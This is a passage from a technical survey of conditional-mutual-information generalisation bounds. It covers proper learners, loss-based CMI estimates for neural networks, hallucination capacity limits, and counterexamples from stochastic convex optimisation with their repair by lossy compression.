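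Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that every class of VC dimension d has a learner whose CMI is at most a constant times d, without the factor ln n. Haghifam and colleagues disprove this for proper learners, which must return a classifier from the class. If the CMI of a learner with no training errors stayed below a constant, its average risk would be at most proportional to 1/n. By Markov's inequality, a number of examples proportional to 1/ε would then suffice for a risk of ε at any fixed confidence level. But for some classes, every proper learner needs a number proportional to (1/ε) ln(1/ε). The same argument rules out a constant limit on evaluated CMI. These results reflect the risk of proper learners on these classes, which falls more slowly than 1/n, rather than a flaw in CMI.

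Other classes do have a constant limit, which Haghifam and colleagues relate to the star number. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in such a way that changing any single label gives another labelling from the class. Thresholds have star number 2. If a class has star number s, the set of all classifiers that fit the training data has a CMI of at most 2s bits. The same bound holds for any algorithm that picks a classifier from this set without using the data again.

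The limit can fail badly if the star number is infinite. For example, the class of classifiers that output "yes" on at most one input has VC dimension 1, but its star number is the number of possible inputs. If the correct label is always "no", the set of classifiers that fit the data determines exactly which inputs are missing from the training set, so the CMI of this set can grow in proportion to n.

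Learners that may return classifiers from outside the class can avoid the restriction on proper learning. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which David Haussler and colleagues proposed, has a leave-one-out guarantee. If it trains on all but one of n + 1 examples, each left out in turn, it gets at most d of the left-out examples wrong. For any learner with no training errors and at most θ such mistakes, Haghifam and colleagues prove that

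evaluated CMI ≤ θ ln((n + 1)/θ) + 2θ ln 2.

With θ = 50 and 10,000 examples, this is 334 nats, which limits the average risk to 4.8%. The leave-one-out guarantee directly limits it to θ/(n + 1), or 0.5%.

Haghifam and colleagues also prove that, for any learner with no training errors, the evaluated CMI per example approaches zero if and only if the average risk does. They call the CMI framework universal for this reason. The result does not provide a new way to prove that a learner generalises, because the proof bounds the information in terms of the risk, and we must already know that the risk is small.

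The supersample can also be constructed differently. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* uses n + m examples, of which a random n form the training set and the other m are ghosts. It also considers dividing the examples into equal blocks and treating each block separately. Setting m = n and using blocks of two gives the usual pairs. With m = 1, the observer has to work out which example the algorithm left out. If there are finitely many possible models, the CMI approaches the ordinary mutual information as m grows. The factor under the square root falls from 2/n for pairs to 1/(2n) in this limit, which accounts for the factor of four between the CMI and mutual-information bounds.

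The best m depends on the problem. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and the algorithm returns their average, with squared distance as the loss. The true generalisation gap is 0.48/n. If m is 1, the average reveals whether the missing toss was heads, which is about 0.67 nats of information regardless of n, so the bound never falls much below 0.58. In simulations, the bound tightened towards the mutual-information bound as m increased. For the threshold algorithm on continuous data, however, the mutual information is infinite, while the conditional mutual information given a supersample of pairs is less than 2 bits.

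### The routes compared

In the table, CMI is in nats and n is the number of training examples.

| Route | Assumption | Limit on CMI | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Prefix code with an average length of L bits | L ln 2 | High-probability guarantee; the limit on the gap doubles |
| Sample compression | k examples determine the model | k ln(2n) | Risk limit of 7.1% instead of 3.2% in the example |
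| Stable compression | Removing unselected examples changes nothing | 2k ln 2 | A factor of 2 in the average risk |
| VC dimension d | Fewest training errors, with consistent tie-breaking | d ln n + 2 | A factor of ln n for some classes; other tie-breaking rules |
| TV stability | Replacing an example changes probabilities by at most δ | δn ln 2 | A gap of order √δ instead of δ, unless the training error is zero |
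| Differential privacy | Replacing an example changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε | ε²n/2 | Adaptive reuse; tighter limits at low training error |
| PAC-Bayes | The prior may depend on the supersample but not the selector | Average KL(Q‖P) | High-probability guarantee, once averaged |
| Uniform stability | Replacing an example changes any loss by at most γ | γ²n²/(2σ²), for evaluated CMI with noise σ | An average squared gap of order γ instead of γ²; other loss functions |
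| Leave-one-out | At most θ errors on n + 1 left-out examples, none in training | θ ln((n + 1)/θ) + 2θ ln 2, for evaluated CMI | A factor of order ln n |

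## Estimating conditional mutual information for neural networks

For ordinary neural networks, the theoretical upper bounds on CMI are usually vacuous, so researchers have tried to estimate CMI by training a network many times. This does not work when CMI is measured from the weights. If we train a network 30 times on different selections from the same supersample, the 30 sets of weights will almost certainly all differ. Each set then occurs with only one selector, so a frequency count would suggest that the weights determine every coin flip in the selector. For a deterministic algorithm this is usually true, because replacing one training image changes at least some digits of the weights. The CMI is then close to n bits, however well the network generalises.

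### From weights to one number per pair

The generalisation gap depends on the weights only through the losses, so the observer can be shown less. By the data-processing inequality, each reduction can only lower the information:

- Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, replace the weights with the network's predictions on the supersample. Their measure is called functional CMI.
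- Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, replace the predictions with the losses, one pair at a time. This is evaluated CMI applied to single pairs.
- Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, replace the two losses in each pair with their difference.

Let Fᵢ be the two predictions for pair i, Lᵢ the two losses, and Δᵢ the loss on the right member minus the loss on the left one. Then

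I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ | Z) ≤ I(Lᵢ; Uᵢ | Z) ≤ I(Fᵢ; Uᵢ | Z) ≤ I(W; Uᵢ | Z).

In a ten-class problem, the two predictions have 100 possible combinations. The two 0–1 losses have four, and their difference has only three possible values: −1, 0 and 1. One number per pair is enough because the ghost loss minus the training loss is either Δᵢ or −Δᵢ, depending on the coin, and the average of this quantity is the generalisation gap. The proof of the CMI bound therefore works for each pair separately, with Δᵢ in place of the model:

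|average gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2 I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ)).

The observer in this version does not see the supersample either, which lowers the information further.

In the earlier threshold example with three pairs of numbers, the threshold reveals 1.75 bits about the three coin flips, which limits the error rate to 58%. To an observer who knows the numbers, the loss differences reveal an average of 0.48 bits per pair, which lowers the limit to 48%. Some of this information comes from pairs without errors. In the pair (88, 55), the classifier gets 55 wrong whenever 55 is the ghost, so a loss difference of zero shows that 55 was in the training set. An observer who doesn't know the numbers can't draw this conclusion and learns only from errors, which reveal an average of 0.29 bits per pair. The limit is then 29%, which is the true error rate on the ghost examples. Wang and Mao prove that a limit computed this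 way equals the true error rate for the 0–1 loss whenever an algorithm makes no training errors.

### The procedure

Hellström and Durisi estimate the information as follows:

1. Draw a supersample from a dataset.
2. Train with a random selector and record the losses on all 2n examples. Repeat this with new selectors, for example 30 times.
3. For each pair, count how often each combination of losses occurred with each result of the coin, and calculate the mutual information from these frequencies.
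4. Insert the estimates into a bound.
5. Repeat with several supersamples and average the results.

For each pair, a table of loss differences against coin results has six cells, so a few dozen runs are enough to estimate its entries roughly. A table of ten-class predictions against coin results would have 200 cells per pair.

The estimates tend to be too high when the true information is low, because an estimate from frequencies can't be negative. Suppose the loss difference for a pair takes two values about equally often, for reasons unrelated to the coin. With 30 runs, chance alone adds about 15 percentage points to that pair's term in the square-root bound. A pair that the network always classifies correctly adds nothing.

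Estimates for single pairs bound only the generalisation gap averaged over training sets. The high-probability bounds of Hellström and Durisi use the information in all 2n losses together, which again cannot be estimated from a few dozen runs because the losses have too many dimensions.

### Turning the estimate into a limit on the error

The square-root bound is very loose when the training error is low. Hellström and Durisi derive an alternative that resembles the tighter form of the PAC-Bayes bound:

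kl(R̂ ‖ (R̂ + R)/2) ≤ average of I(Lᵢ; Uᵢ | Z) over the pairs.

The midpoint of the two risks appears because, if the coins were independent of the losses, the selected examples would have the average loss of the whole supersample.

Wang and Mao (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information*, use an argument related to betting. Let G be the ghost loss minus the training loss in one pair. If the coin were independent of the losses, G would average zero, so 1 + tG would average 1 for any t between −1 and 1. The change-of-measure inequality then gives

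E[ln(1 + tG)] ≤ I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ).

We can think of t as the share of their money that a gambler stakes on the member with the higher loss being the ghost. The left-hand side is the average growth of the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. If there are no training errors, G is either 0 or 1, and setting t = 1 shows that the risk is at most I/ln 2. In other cases, replacing the logarithm with a parabola that lies below it gives

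|average gap| ≤ average of 2I + √(2vI),

where v is the average squared loss difference for the pair. The limit is therefore lower when the two losses seldom differ.

The same method works if we replace the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information with another measure of how much two distributions differ. Wang and Mao call the resulting quantity f-information. Their best results use the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p − √q)², where p is the true joint probability of a loss difference and a coin result, and q is what that probability would be if the two were independent.

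Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, need only one loss from each pair. The coin determines whether that example is in the training set. If it is, the model gets it wrong with probability R̂, and otherwise with probability R. For the 0–1 loss, the information this loss gives about the coin is exactly

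H((R̂ + R)/2) − (H(R̂) + H(R))/2.

We can solve this for R given the information and the training error, as long as R is at least R̂ and the algorithm treats all training examples alike. For other losses between 0 and 1, Dong and colleagues round each loss at random, so that a loss of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* extends the equality for the 0–1 loss to supersamples with different numbers of training and ghost examples, including those with a single ghost example.

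The table compares these limits for a network that makes no training errors and gets each ghost example wrong with probability 5%. The loss difference then gives 0.05 bits (0.035 nats) of information about each coin, and a single loss gives 0.018 nats.

| Bound | Limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Square root, √(2I) | 26.3% |
| Squared loss difference, 2I + √(2vI) | 12.8% |
| Linear, I/0.366 | 9.5% |
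| Squared Hellinger information | 8.6% |
| KL form | 6.8% |
| No training errors, I/ln 2 | 5.0% |
| Single loss, exact formula | 5.0% |

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hellström and Durisi trained a small convolutional network to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart, using 75, 250, 1,000 or 4,000 images from MNIST. For each size they trained 150 networks, using five supersamples with 30 selectors each. For CIFAR-10 they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet, on two supersamples with 40 selectors each.

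With up to 1,000 MNIST images, every network reached zero training error, and I/ln 2 was the bound closest to the measured test error. With 4,000 images, some networks made training errors, so this bound no longer applied and the KL form was the tightest. The KL form was also much tighter than the square-root form on CIFAR-10.

Hellström and Durisi also tested the bounds on networks that overfitted. They replaced half or all of the MNIST labels with random ones, and the networks still fitted almost all of them. The bounds remained reasonable estimates of the test error, whereas earlier information-theoretic bounds had been vacuous for random labels. When Hellström and Durisi varied the learning rate, width and depth, the bounds correctly identified the settings with the lowest and highest test errors.

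Wang and Mao repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments for their 2024 paper and added linear classifiers on artificial data. Bounds based on the squared Hellinger distance were the tightest in every case except the two-class linear problem. Some of these bounds contain the true generalisation gap on the right-hand side, so they show how tight the method could be but are not guarantees. On the harder problems, a version without the true gap was still tighter than all the bounds based on other kinds of information.

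### Gradient descent with added noise

If the training algorithm adds noise to the weights, researchers can bound the information in the weights themselves. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step. Suppose that exchanging the two members of one pair would move the next step by a distance d, and that the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. For an observer who considers both members equally likely, the step reveals at most d²/(8σ²) nats about the coin that chose between them. If d is 0.2σ, this is 0.005 nats. If the bound for every step is the same, their sum exceeds the coin's total information of 0.69 nats after 139 steps and keeps growing.

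Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened generalization bounds based on conditional mutual information*, avoid this by letting the observer learn from earlier steps. In a simplified form, the observer assigns a probability π to one outcome of the coin flip and predicts the next step as a weighted average of the two possible steps. The average information from that step is at most π(1 − π)d²/2σ². Once the observer is 99% sure, a step with d = 0.2σ adds at most about 0.0002 nats, so the total levels off.

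Hellström and Durisi compared their loss-based bounds with Negrea and colleagues' 2019 weight-based bound for SGLD. On MNIST, the weight-based bound was lower at the start of training, but the loss-based bounds were lower later. Hellström and Durisi suggest that the upward bias of their estimates may explain part of the early difference. On CIFAR-10, the KL form was the tightest from the start.

### Why not just use a test set?

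These estimates require n labelled ghost examples, which could instead serve as a test set for the network. With 4,000 held-out images and one training run, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the population risk by the measured error plus 1.9 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The CMI estimate on MNIST took 150 training runs and bounds only an average over training sets.

Dong and colleagues' exact formula strengthens this objection. For the error rate, their information measure is a function of the training and test errors, so estimating it amounts to measuring the test error. The close agreement between bounds and test errors in the experiments therefore doesn't explain why the networks generalise. Hellström and Durisi suggest that such bounds might guide network design, but a test set would rank the designs at least as well.

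The estimates are more useful for finding where a proof makes the bound loose. If the weights contain a full bit of information per pair while the loss differences contain only a few hundredths, a useful bound has to use the network's outputs. Individual estimates also show which training examples can be identified from the losses, which matters for privacy.

The improved inequalities help whenever a theorem limits the information without using ghost data. For example, if a theorem limits the CMI to 100 bits for 10,000 training examples and the average training error is 1%, the square-root bound limits the average risk to 12.8%, and the KL form limits it to 4.3%.

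### Bounds based on internal representations

Instead of weights or predictions, the observer can look at a network's representation of each input, which is the output of one of its middle layers. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2023) do this in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*. They measure complexity by the KL divergence between the distribution of the representations of all training and ghost examples and a symmetric prior, which stays the same when training and ghost examples are exchanged. Like the PAC-Bayes priors that see the whole supersample, this prior can't reveal which examples the network was trained on. They call the KL divergence the minimum description length, although it is not the length of a code for the network. Their bound can be non-vacuous even for a deterministic network.

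This measure differs from the mutual information between an input and its representation, which earlier work often linked to generalisation. A network can keep many details of each input without treating training examples differently from new ones.

In *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025), the same researchers learn a mixture of Gaussians as the prior during training and penalise the network for representations that diverge from it. In their experiments, this worked better than the variational information bottleneck, a common method that also penalises information in the representations. A penalty of this kind can improve the network during training, which a test set cannot do.

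### Learned rules, memorised facts and hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents a plausible falsehood as fact. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses CMI to study how much a model must remember to avoid this. It considers N possible claims, of which a random n are true, and a model trained on all the true ones. The selector therefore determines both which claims are true and which ones the model has seen. If an observer who sees the model's losses learns little about the selector, the generalisation gap is small. Here, though, the model needs a lot of information about the selector to avoid hallucinating, because no rule distinguishes the true claims from the false ones.

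Suppose the model's confidence scores contain at most R nats per fact about the selector, and we accept every claim with a score above some threshold. If this accepts a share α of the true claims, and true claims are rare, then it also accepts a share of the false claims of at least

exp(−(R + H(α))/α),

with the entropy H in nats. If it accepts all true claims, the limit is e^(−R).

For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false dates. A model that stores 5 bits per person and accepts every true birthday must also accept about 1/32 of the false dates, or 11 per person. Raising the threshold reduces this number only by also rejecting true birthdays. If the model accepts half of the true birthdays, the minimum falls to about 0.02% of the false dates.

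Xu and colleagues then add rules, such as that the mother of someone's father is their grandmother. Let Θ stand for the rules, B for the basic facts that no rule implies, and Z for all the facts that follow from both. The training set S is a random selection K from Z. The information that the model W contains about its training set then has three parts:

I(W;S) = I(W;Θ) + I(W;B|Θ) + I(W;K|Z).

The three parts are information about the rules, information about the basic facts, and excess memorisation of which facts were in the training set. The third part is a form of CMI in which the selector picks any n of the N facts instead of one from each pair.

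If a model can hold only a limited amount of information about its training set, the bits it uses for rules or excess memorisation are unavailable for facts. Suppose the limit is 100,000 bits and the model must recognise 10,000 basic facts. If it uses all its capacity for them, it has 10 bits per fact and must accept at least 0.1% of the false claims. If rules take up 20,000 bits and excess memorisation 10,000, only 7 bits per fact remain, and this minimum rises to 0.8%.

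The generalisation gap gives a weak lower bound on excess memorisation. With 10,000 training facts, 10,000 held-out facts, and a gap of 10 percentage points, the theorem guarantees only 72 bits. The true amount could be far larger, so a small gap does not show that the model wastes little capacity.

To test the competition between rules and facts, Xu and colleagues trained small Transformers (0.66 to 18.4 million parameters) on artificial facts about relations between entities. They set the threshold just low enough to accept every true fact, then counted how many false basic claims it also accepted. Each training set contained 24,704 basic facts, the same number of rule-derived facts as the other sets, and either 16, 256 or 6,400 rules. Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size that had fewer rules to learn. Larger models accepted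 fewer false claims.

Small models usually did best with an intermediate share of rule-derived facts in the training data, while larger models were less sensitive to the mix. This pattern agrees with the theory, but Xu and colleagues did not measure the three information terms, so the experiments do not show how the models divided their capacity.

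## Where mutual-information bounds fail, and the repair by lossy compression

For classifiers that make no training errors, the evaluated CMI per example approaches zero exactly when the average risk does. This equivalence fails for other loss functions, where an algorithm can have almost no generalisation gap even though its weights, or just its losses, reveal nearly every coin flip in the selector. The clearest cases come from stochastic convex optimisation, where researchers already know how well the best algorithms perform.

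### Learning at a rate that does not depend on dimension

In stochastic convex optimisation, the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, so the loss at the average of two weight vectors is never higher than the average of their losses. The weights must lie in a ball, here of radius 1, and moving them by some distance changes the loss on any example by at most that distance. The loss on an example can therefore vary by at most 2 across the ball. The aim is a low excess risk, which is the population risk minus the lowest population risk of any model in the ball.

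Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) starts from a known stability theorem for gradient descent. With n training examples and n² steps of size 1/(n√n), the theorem limits the average generalisation gap to 8/√n, or 0.08 for 10,000 examples. This limit does not depend on the number of weights. The excess risk also falls as 1/√n, the best possible rate for this class of problems.

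Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, argues that this is an ideal setting for studying models with more weights than examples. Some weight vectors that minimise the training loss overfit unless the number of examples grows with the number of weights. Well-chosen algorithms avoid this. As with neural networks, then, the capacity of the model class does not explain why they generalise. An information-theoretic explanation of deep learning should at least work in this much simpler case.

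Haghifam and colleagues adapt the CMI bound to the setting:

average gap ≤ √(8 CMI/n).

CMI is at most n ln 2 nats. At that value, the bound on the generalisation gap is 2.35, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 2.

### How the weights give away the training set

One of Haghifam and colleagues' constructions is the problem that Wang and Mao used to illustrate their stability bound, in which each example is a list of 2n² numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in a random position. The loss is minus the weight at that position. With n = 10,000 there are 200 million positions, and gradient descent from zero goes as follows:

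1. Every step raises the weight at each training example's position by the same amount. After n² steps these weights are 1/√n, or 0.01, and all the others are still 0.
2. The loss is −0.01 on a training example and almost always 0 on a new one, so the generalisation gap is 0.01.
3. An observer who knows the supersample looks up the two positions in each pair. The example with the nonzero weight is the one used for training.
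4. This fails only if the ghost example happens to share its position with a training example. On average that affects half a pair out of 10,000, so the CMI is at least 9,999.5 bits.

The high dimension makes this possible. Two examples rarely share a position, so each training example changes a weight that hardly any other example uses. The change identifies the example but has almost no effect on the loss on other examples.

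Loss-based CMI has the same problem. An observer who sees only the losses finds −0.01 for one member of each pair and 0 for the other, which again reveals the coin flip. Mutual information depends on whether the two losses can be told apart, not on how large the difference is, so measuring the information separately for each pair does not help.

### Why added noise does not hide it

Haghifam and colleagues show that adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights, as PAC-Bayes bounds for networks usually do, does not hide the training set in a second problem. The examples in this problem are lists of random 0s and 1s, and the number of weights is 1.5n² · 2ⁿ. For n = 20, there are about 629 million weights, and around 600 of the coordinates are 0 in every training example. The loss function is designed so that gradient descent gives the weights in these coordinates a size of 0.005 and keeps the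 others much closer to zero. The observer can therefore tell from the trained weights which coordinates were always 0. A ghost example has a 0 in all 600 of them with probability 2^(−600), so the observer can recognise it.

Adding noise with standard deviation σ to each of D weights moves the weight vector by about σ√D. To keep this distance below 0.1, σ must be below 0.000004, which is more than a thousand times smaller than the weights the noise is meant to hide. Noise strong enough to hide them would change the loss substantially. By the theorem, for large n, the information term and the change in loss together stay above a constant at every noise level, while the true generalisation gap shrinks as 1/√n.

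Two PAC-Bayes bounds also fail on this problem, one with the prior that is best on average and one with a prior that depends on the supersample. These results concern gradient descent and noise of equal strength in every direction. They leave open whether another algorithm or surrogate would do better.

### Every accurate learner carries the information

Livni proves a result for all algorithms, using ordinary mutual information. Each example has D coordinates, each equal to ±1/√D with a slight bias towards one sign, and the loss is the squared distance between the weights and the example. The best weights are the mean of the distribution, so the learner has to estimate D unknown biases. A fingerprinting lemma from privacy research shows that any good estimate must be correlated with the training examples.

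For an algorithm that needs n examples to reach an excess risk of ε, some distribution of this kind makes the mutual information at least of order D/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. At the optimal rate, where ε is about 1/√n, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is at least of order √D/n^2.25, so it becomes vacuous when D is much larger than n^4.5. The constant in the proof is tiny, so the result describes what happens as D grows but does not give an estimate for realistic sizes.

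The cause is different from the one in the threshold problem, where a single weight could have infinitely many digits. Rounding the weights to a fine grid hardly changes the loss here, and Livni shows that some algorithms need only about D log n bits. But even D bits are too many if D is far larger than n. The result also doesn't show that the learner retains information about many examples, since one memorised example could account for all D bits.

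CMI is at most one bit per example, so it could have avoided this problem. Livni left open whether a learner with the optimal rate can have a CMI well below √n. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that it cannot. When the dimension is at least of order n² log n, every algorithm that reliably reaches an excess risk of ε has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some distribution. The best algorithms need only about 1/ε² examples, so their CMI on such a distribution is a constant fraction of n, and the CMI bound does not shrink as n grows.

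Their hard problem uses the same kind of examples, and the loss is the negative inner product of the weights and the example. Suppose the biases are negligible and the algorithm returns the average of 100 training examples, rescaled to length 1. With 10⁸ coordinates, the inner product of these weights with a training example is about 0.1, while with a ghost example it is typically 0.0001, so a simple threshold separates the two groups. The proof shows that the weights returned by any accurate learner must have unusually large inner products, suitably weighted, with about 1/ε² of the training examples.

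The result extends to algorithms that may return weights outside the ball, if the loss penalises distance from the ball, and to CMI measured one pair at a time. Strong convexity, which requires the loss to curve upwards at a minimum rate in every direction, reduces the CMI only to order 1/ε, and learners then also need only about 1/ε examples, so the bound is still of constant size. Because sample compression schemes of small size have small CMI, Attias and colleagues conclude that no such scheme whose size is independent of n and the dimension can learn these problems at the optimal rate.

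CMI can still prove that learning is possible at a slower rate. An algorithm that trains on only k of its n examples has a CMI of at most k bits and an excess risk of order 1/√k. With k = √n, both the excess risk and the CMI bound are of order n^(−1/4). For 10,000 examples, this is 0.1, compared with the optimal 0.01. Because of the 1/ε² lower bound, no other algorithm can get a better worst-case rate from the CMI bound.

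### Memorisation as recoverable membership

A large CMI does not by itself mean that anyone can identify individual training examples, because the information may be spread over many coin flips, as in the example of a model that reveals only their parity. Attias and colleagues therefore define memorisation through a game. An adversary knows the trained model and the data distribution, receives one example at a time, and decides whether the algorithm trained on it. The adversary must meet two conditions:

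- The probability of wrongly accusing even one of n fresh examples is at most ξ, which can be as small as desired.
- With at least some constant probability, the adversary correctly identifies m or more of the training examples.

For every learner that uses the optimal number of examples, there is a distribution on which an efficient adversary can identify about 1/ε² of the training examples. This is a constant fraction of the training set, up to logarithmic factors. Under strong convexity, the adversary can identify about 1/ε examples, which is again proportional to the number the learner needs.

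Attias and colleagues conclude that learning with so few examples requires memorisation. This requirement concerns the number of memorised examples, not their share of the data. A learner with far more data than it needs can ignore most of it, and it does not memorise the examples it ignores. Because the theorem uses a data distribution that depends on the algorithm, it does not show how much an algorithm memorises on ordinary data. Recognising a training example when shown it is also easier than reconstructing it from the weights.

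### Compressing the model before measuring its information

Rate–distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression, gives the smallest number of bits needed to describe a quantity to within a given error. It suggests bounding the generalisation gap by using the information in a coarse version of the model and adding the change in the gap that the coarsening causes.

Earlier papers applied this idea to ordinary mutual information. Sefidgaran and Zaidi obtained a lossy bound that shrinks as n grows on a counterexample from Haghifam and colleagues. In 2024, Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues combined lossy compression with slicing, which projects the weights onto a few random directions. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) extends this combination to CMI.

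Let W be the D trained weights and Θ a random matrix with D rows and d columns, drawn independently of the data. The projection ΘᵀW consists of d numbers. Quantising it, or adding noise, gives a compressed model Ŵ, and multiplying by Θ turns this back into a surrogate ΘŴ with D weights. The theorem states that

average gap of W ≤ E[√(2Δ · CMI(Ŵ)/n)] + ε.

Here CMI(Ŵ) is the information Ŵ gives about the selector for a particular supersample and projection, and the expectation averages over both. Δ is the average squared difference between the surrogate's losses on the two members of a pair. The distortion ε is an upper bound on the average gap of W minus that of ΘŴ. The proof is the same as for the ordinary CMI bound, except that it keeps the squared loss differences instead of replacing them with their largest possible value.

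For the linear loss of Attias and colleagues, one random direction is enough:

1. Draw D standard normal numbers and take their inner product with the weights. If the result lies outside the range from −1 to 1, replace it with 0.
2. Add noise drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4. The sum lies between −1.4 and 1.4, so it carries at most ln(1.4/0.4), or 1.25 nats, about the training set, whatever n and D are.
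3. Multiply the sum by the D normal numbers to get the surrogate.

The first term of the bound is then at most 4.4/√n and the distortion is at most 2.6/√n. Sefidgaran and colleagues round the total up to 8/√n. The result holds for every algorithm that returns weights in the ball, every dimension and every distribution over examples of length at most 1. It also gives a 1/√n rate for the strongly convex problem and Livni's problem, because the extra squared terms in those losses do not affect the gap.

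Noise can hide a single number more easily than D separate weights, but the surrogate's loss on an individual example can differ from the original's by an amount of order 1. The distortion is still small because errors of opposite sign cancel on average. Haghifam and colleagues had instead measured the size of the change in loss, which prevents this cancellation. The new theorem for linear losses also does not cover their second construction, because its loss contains squared weights multiplied by the data.

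Sefidgaran and colleagues also treat losses that, for each example, apply a function to a single inner product involving the weights. The function must not change too steeply, but the losses need not be convex. Their proof uses about √n random directions and gives a rate of n^(−1/4), but they expect other methods to give 1/√n.

A further extension covers networks trained in a random subspace, like those of Lotfi and colleagues. Bounds for noisy gradient descent become vacuous when the noise is zero, so the analysis adds fictitious noise to every step and counts its effect on the loss as distortion. This effect fades over time if each training step brings any two weight vectors closer together. Researchers have proved this property for smooth, strongly convex losses, a class that excludes most neural networks.

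### How much of the work compression does

The table compares bounds on the generalisation gap for the problem where each example contains a single 1, at n = 10,000. The bound with squared loss differences comes from the new theorem without projection or quantisation.

| Method | Limit on the average gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CMI bound | 2.35 |
| Stability of gradient descent | 0.08 |
| Projected and quantised CMI bound | 0.08 |
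| CMI bound with squared loss differences | 0.012 |
| Direct calculation for linear losses | 0.010 |
| True gap | 0.010 |

Keeping the squared loss differences is enough to repair the bound here. The two losses in a pair differ by 0.01, so Δ is 0.0001. Even at the largest possible CMI, the limit on the gap is √(2 × 0.0001 × 0.693), or 0.012. This also works for the hard distributions of Attias and colleagues. Their dimension is so high that the differences between paired examples are almost perpendicular to one another, so a weight vector of length 1 cannot have large inner products with many of them. This keeps Δ to about 2/n and the limit on the gap to about 1.7/√n.

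Compression is necessary in other cases. If an algorithm stores its training set in the later digits of a single weight, the CMI can be n bits while Δ stays large, because the leading digits produce different losses on different examples. Adding noise to the weight removes those later digits and hardly changes the loss.

The direct calculation in the table bounds the gap without information theory. With a linear loss, the gap is the inner product of the weights with the difference between the average training example and the true mean. The average length of that difference is at most 1/√n, so the average gap is also at most 1/√n for any algorithm that returns weights in the ball. Livni had already pointed out that standard uniform convergence gives the 1/√n rate for his counterexample. Sefidgaran and colleagues use a similar limit on the same difference to bound their distortion. Their theorem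 shows that a CMI bound can be made to reach the right rate on these problems, but it isn't needed to explain why the algorithms generalise.

Haghifam and colleagues warn that a surrogate bound can become circular if its distortion term allows changes in loss to cancel. For example, if the surrogate always has zero weights, its CMI and its gap are both zero. The distortion then equals the original gap, so the gap is bounded only by itself. A signed distortion term is therefore useful only if someone can bound it without already knowing the gap. In the linear problem, the distortion falls exponentially as the number of directions d increases, while the upper bound on the CMI grows in proportion to d, so with enough directions the information term accounts for most of the bound.

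### Does good learning require memorisation?

Sefidgaran and colleagues use the surrogate to argue that memorisation is unnecessary for good generalisation. With 500r ln n random directions, for any chosen r > 0, the surrogate's average gap is within order n^(−r) of the original's, and its CMI grows only like ln n. They prove that when CMI/n tends to zero, an adversary who identifies a constant fraction of the training set with some probability must also mistake a fresh example for a training example with at least that probability. This holds even if the adversary knows the projection.

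The guarantee needs a large training set. At r = 1, the proof limits the CMI to about 8,800 bits for 10,000 examples, which is close to the maximum. For a million examples, the limit is about 13,000 bits, or 1.3% of the maximum.

A surrogate can match the original model's generalisation gap and still be much less accurate. On the strongly convex problem, it is far worse than a model with zero weights, which has learned nothing. Attias and colleagues show that the excess risk there is half the squared distance between the weights and the true mean. Sefidgaran and colleagues calculate that the surrogate's squared length is roughly D/d times that of the original. With a million examples, 1.4 × 10¹³ weights and d = 6,900, the surrogate of an original of length 1 has an excess risk of about a billion, compared with at most 0.5 for zero weights. The generalisation gaps still match because the squared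 length of the weights adds the same amount to the training loss and the population risk.

On the linear problem, the surrogate's population risk matches the original's on average, but only because its weights lie far outside the ball. In the same example, they are about 45,000 times too long. Shrinking them to fit reduces their useful part by the same factor, which leaves a model hardly better than one with zero weights. Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem of Attias and colleagues requires bounded weights, so it does not apply to their surrogate. The two results are compatible because a small gap does not require memorisation, even though optimal accuracy with weights in the ball does on the worst distributions.

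Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove a theorem that directly compares population risks on the linear problem. For any r below 1/2, a surrogate with about n^(2r) directions has an average population risk within order n^(−r) of the original's, and no adversary can reliably identify a constant fraction of its training set. The projection must suit the data distribution, which a learner does not know. With a million examples and r = 0.4, the surrogate needs about 63,000 directions, and the difference in risk is of order 0.004, compared with an optimal excess risk of order 0.001. Training on a random 63,000 of the million examples also gives an excess risk of order 0.004. This subsampling limits the CMI to 63,000 bits, keeps the weights inside the ball and works for every distribution.
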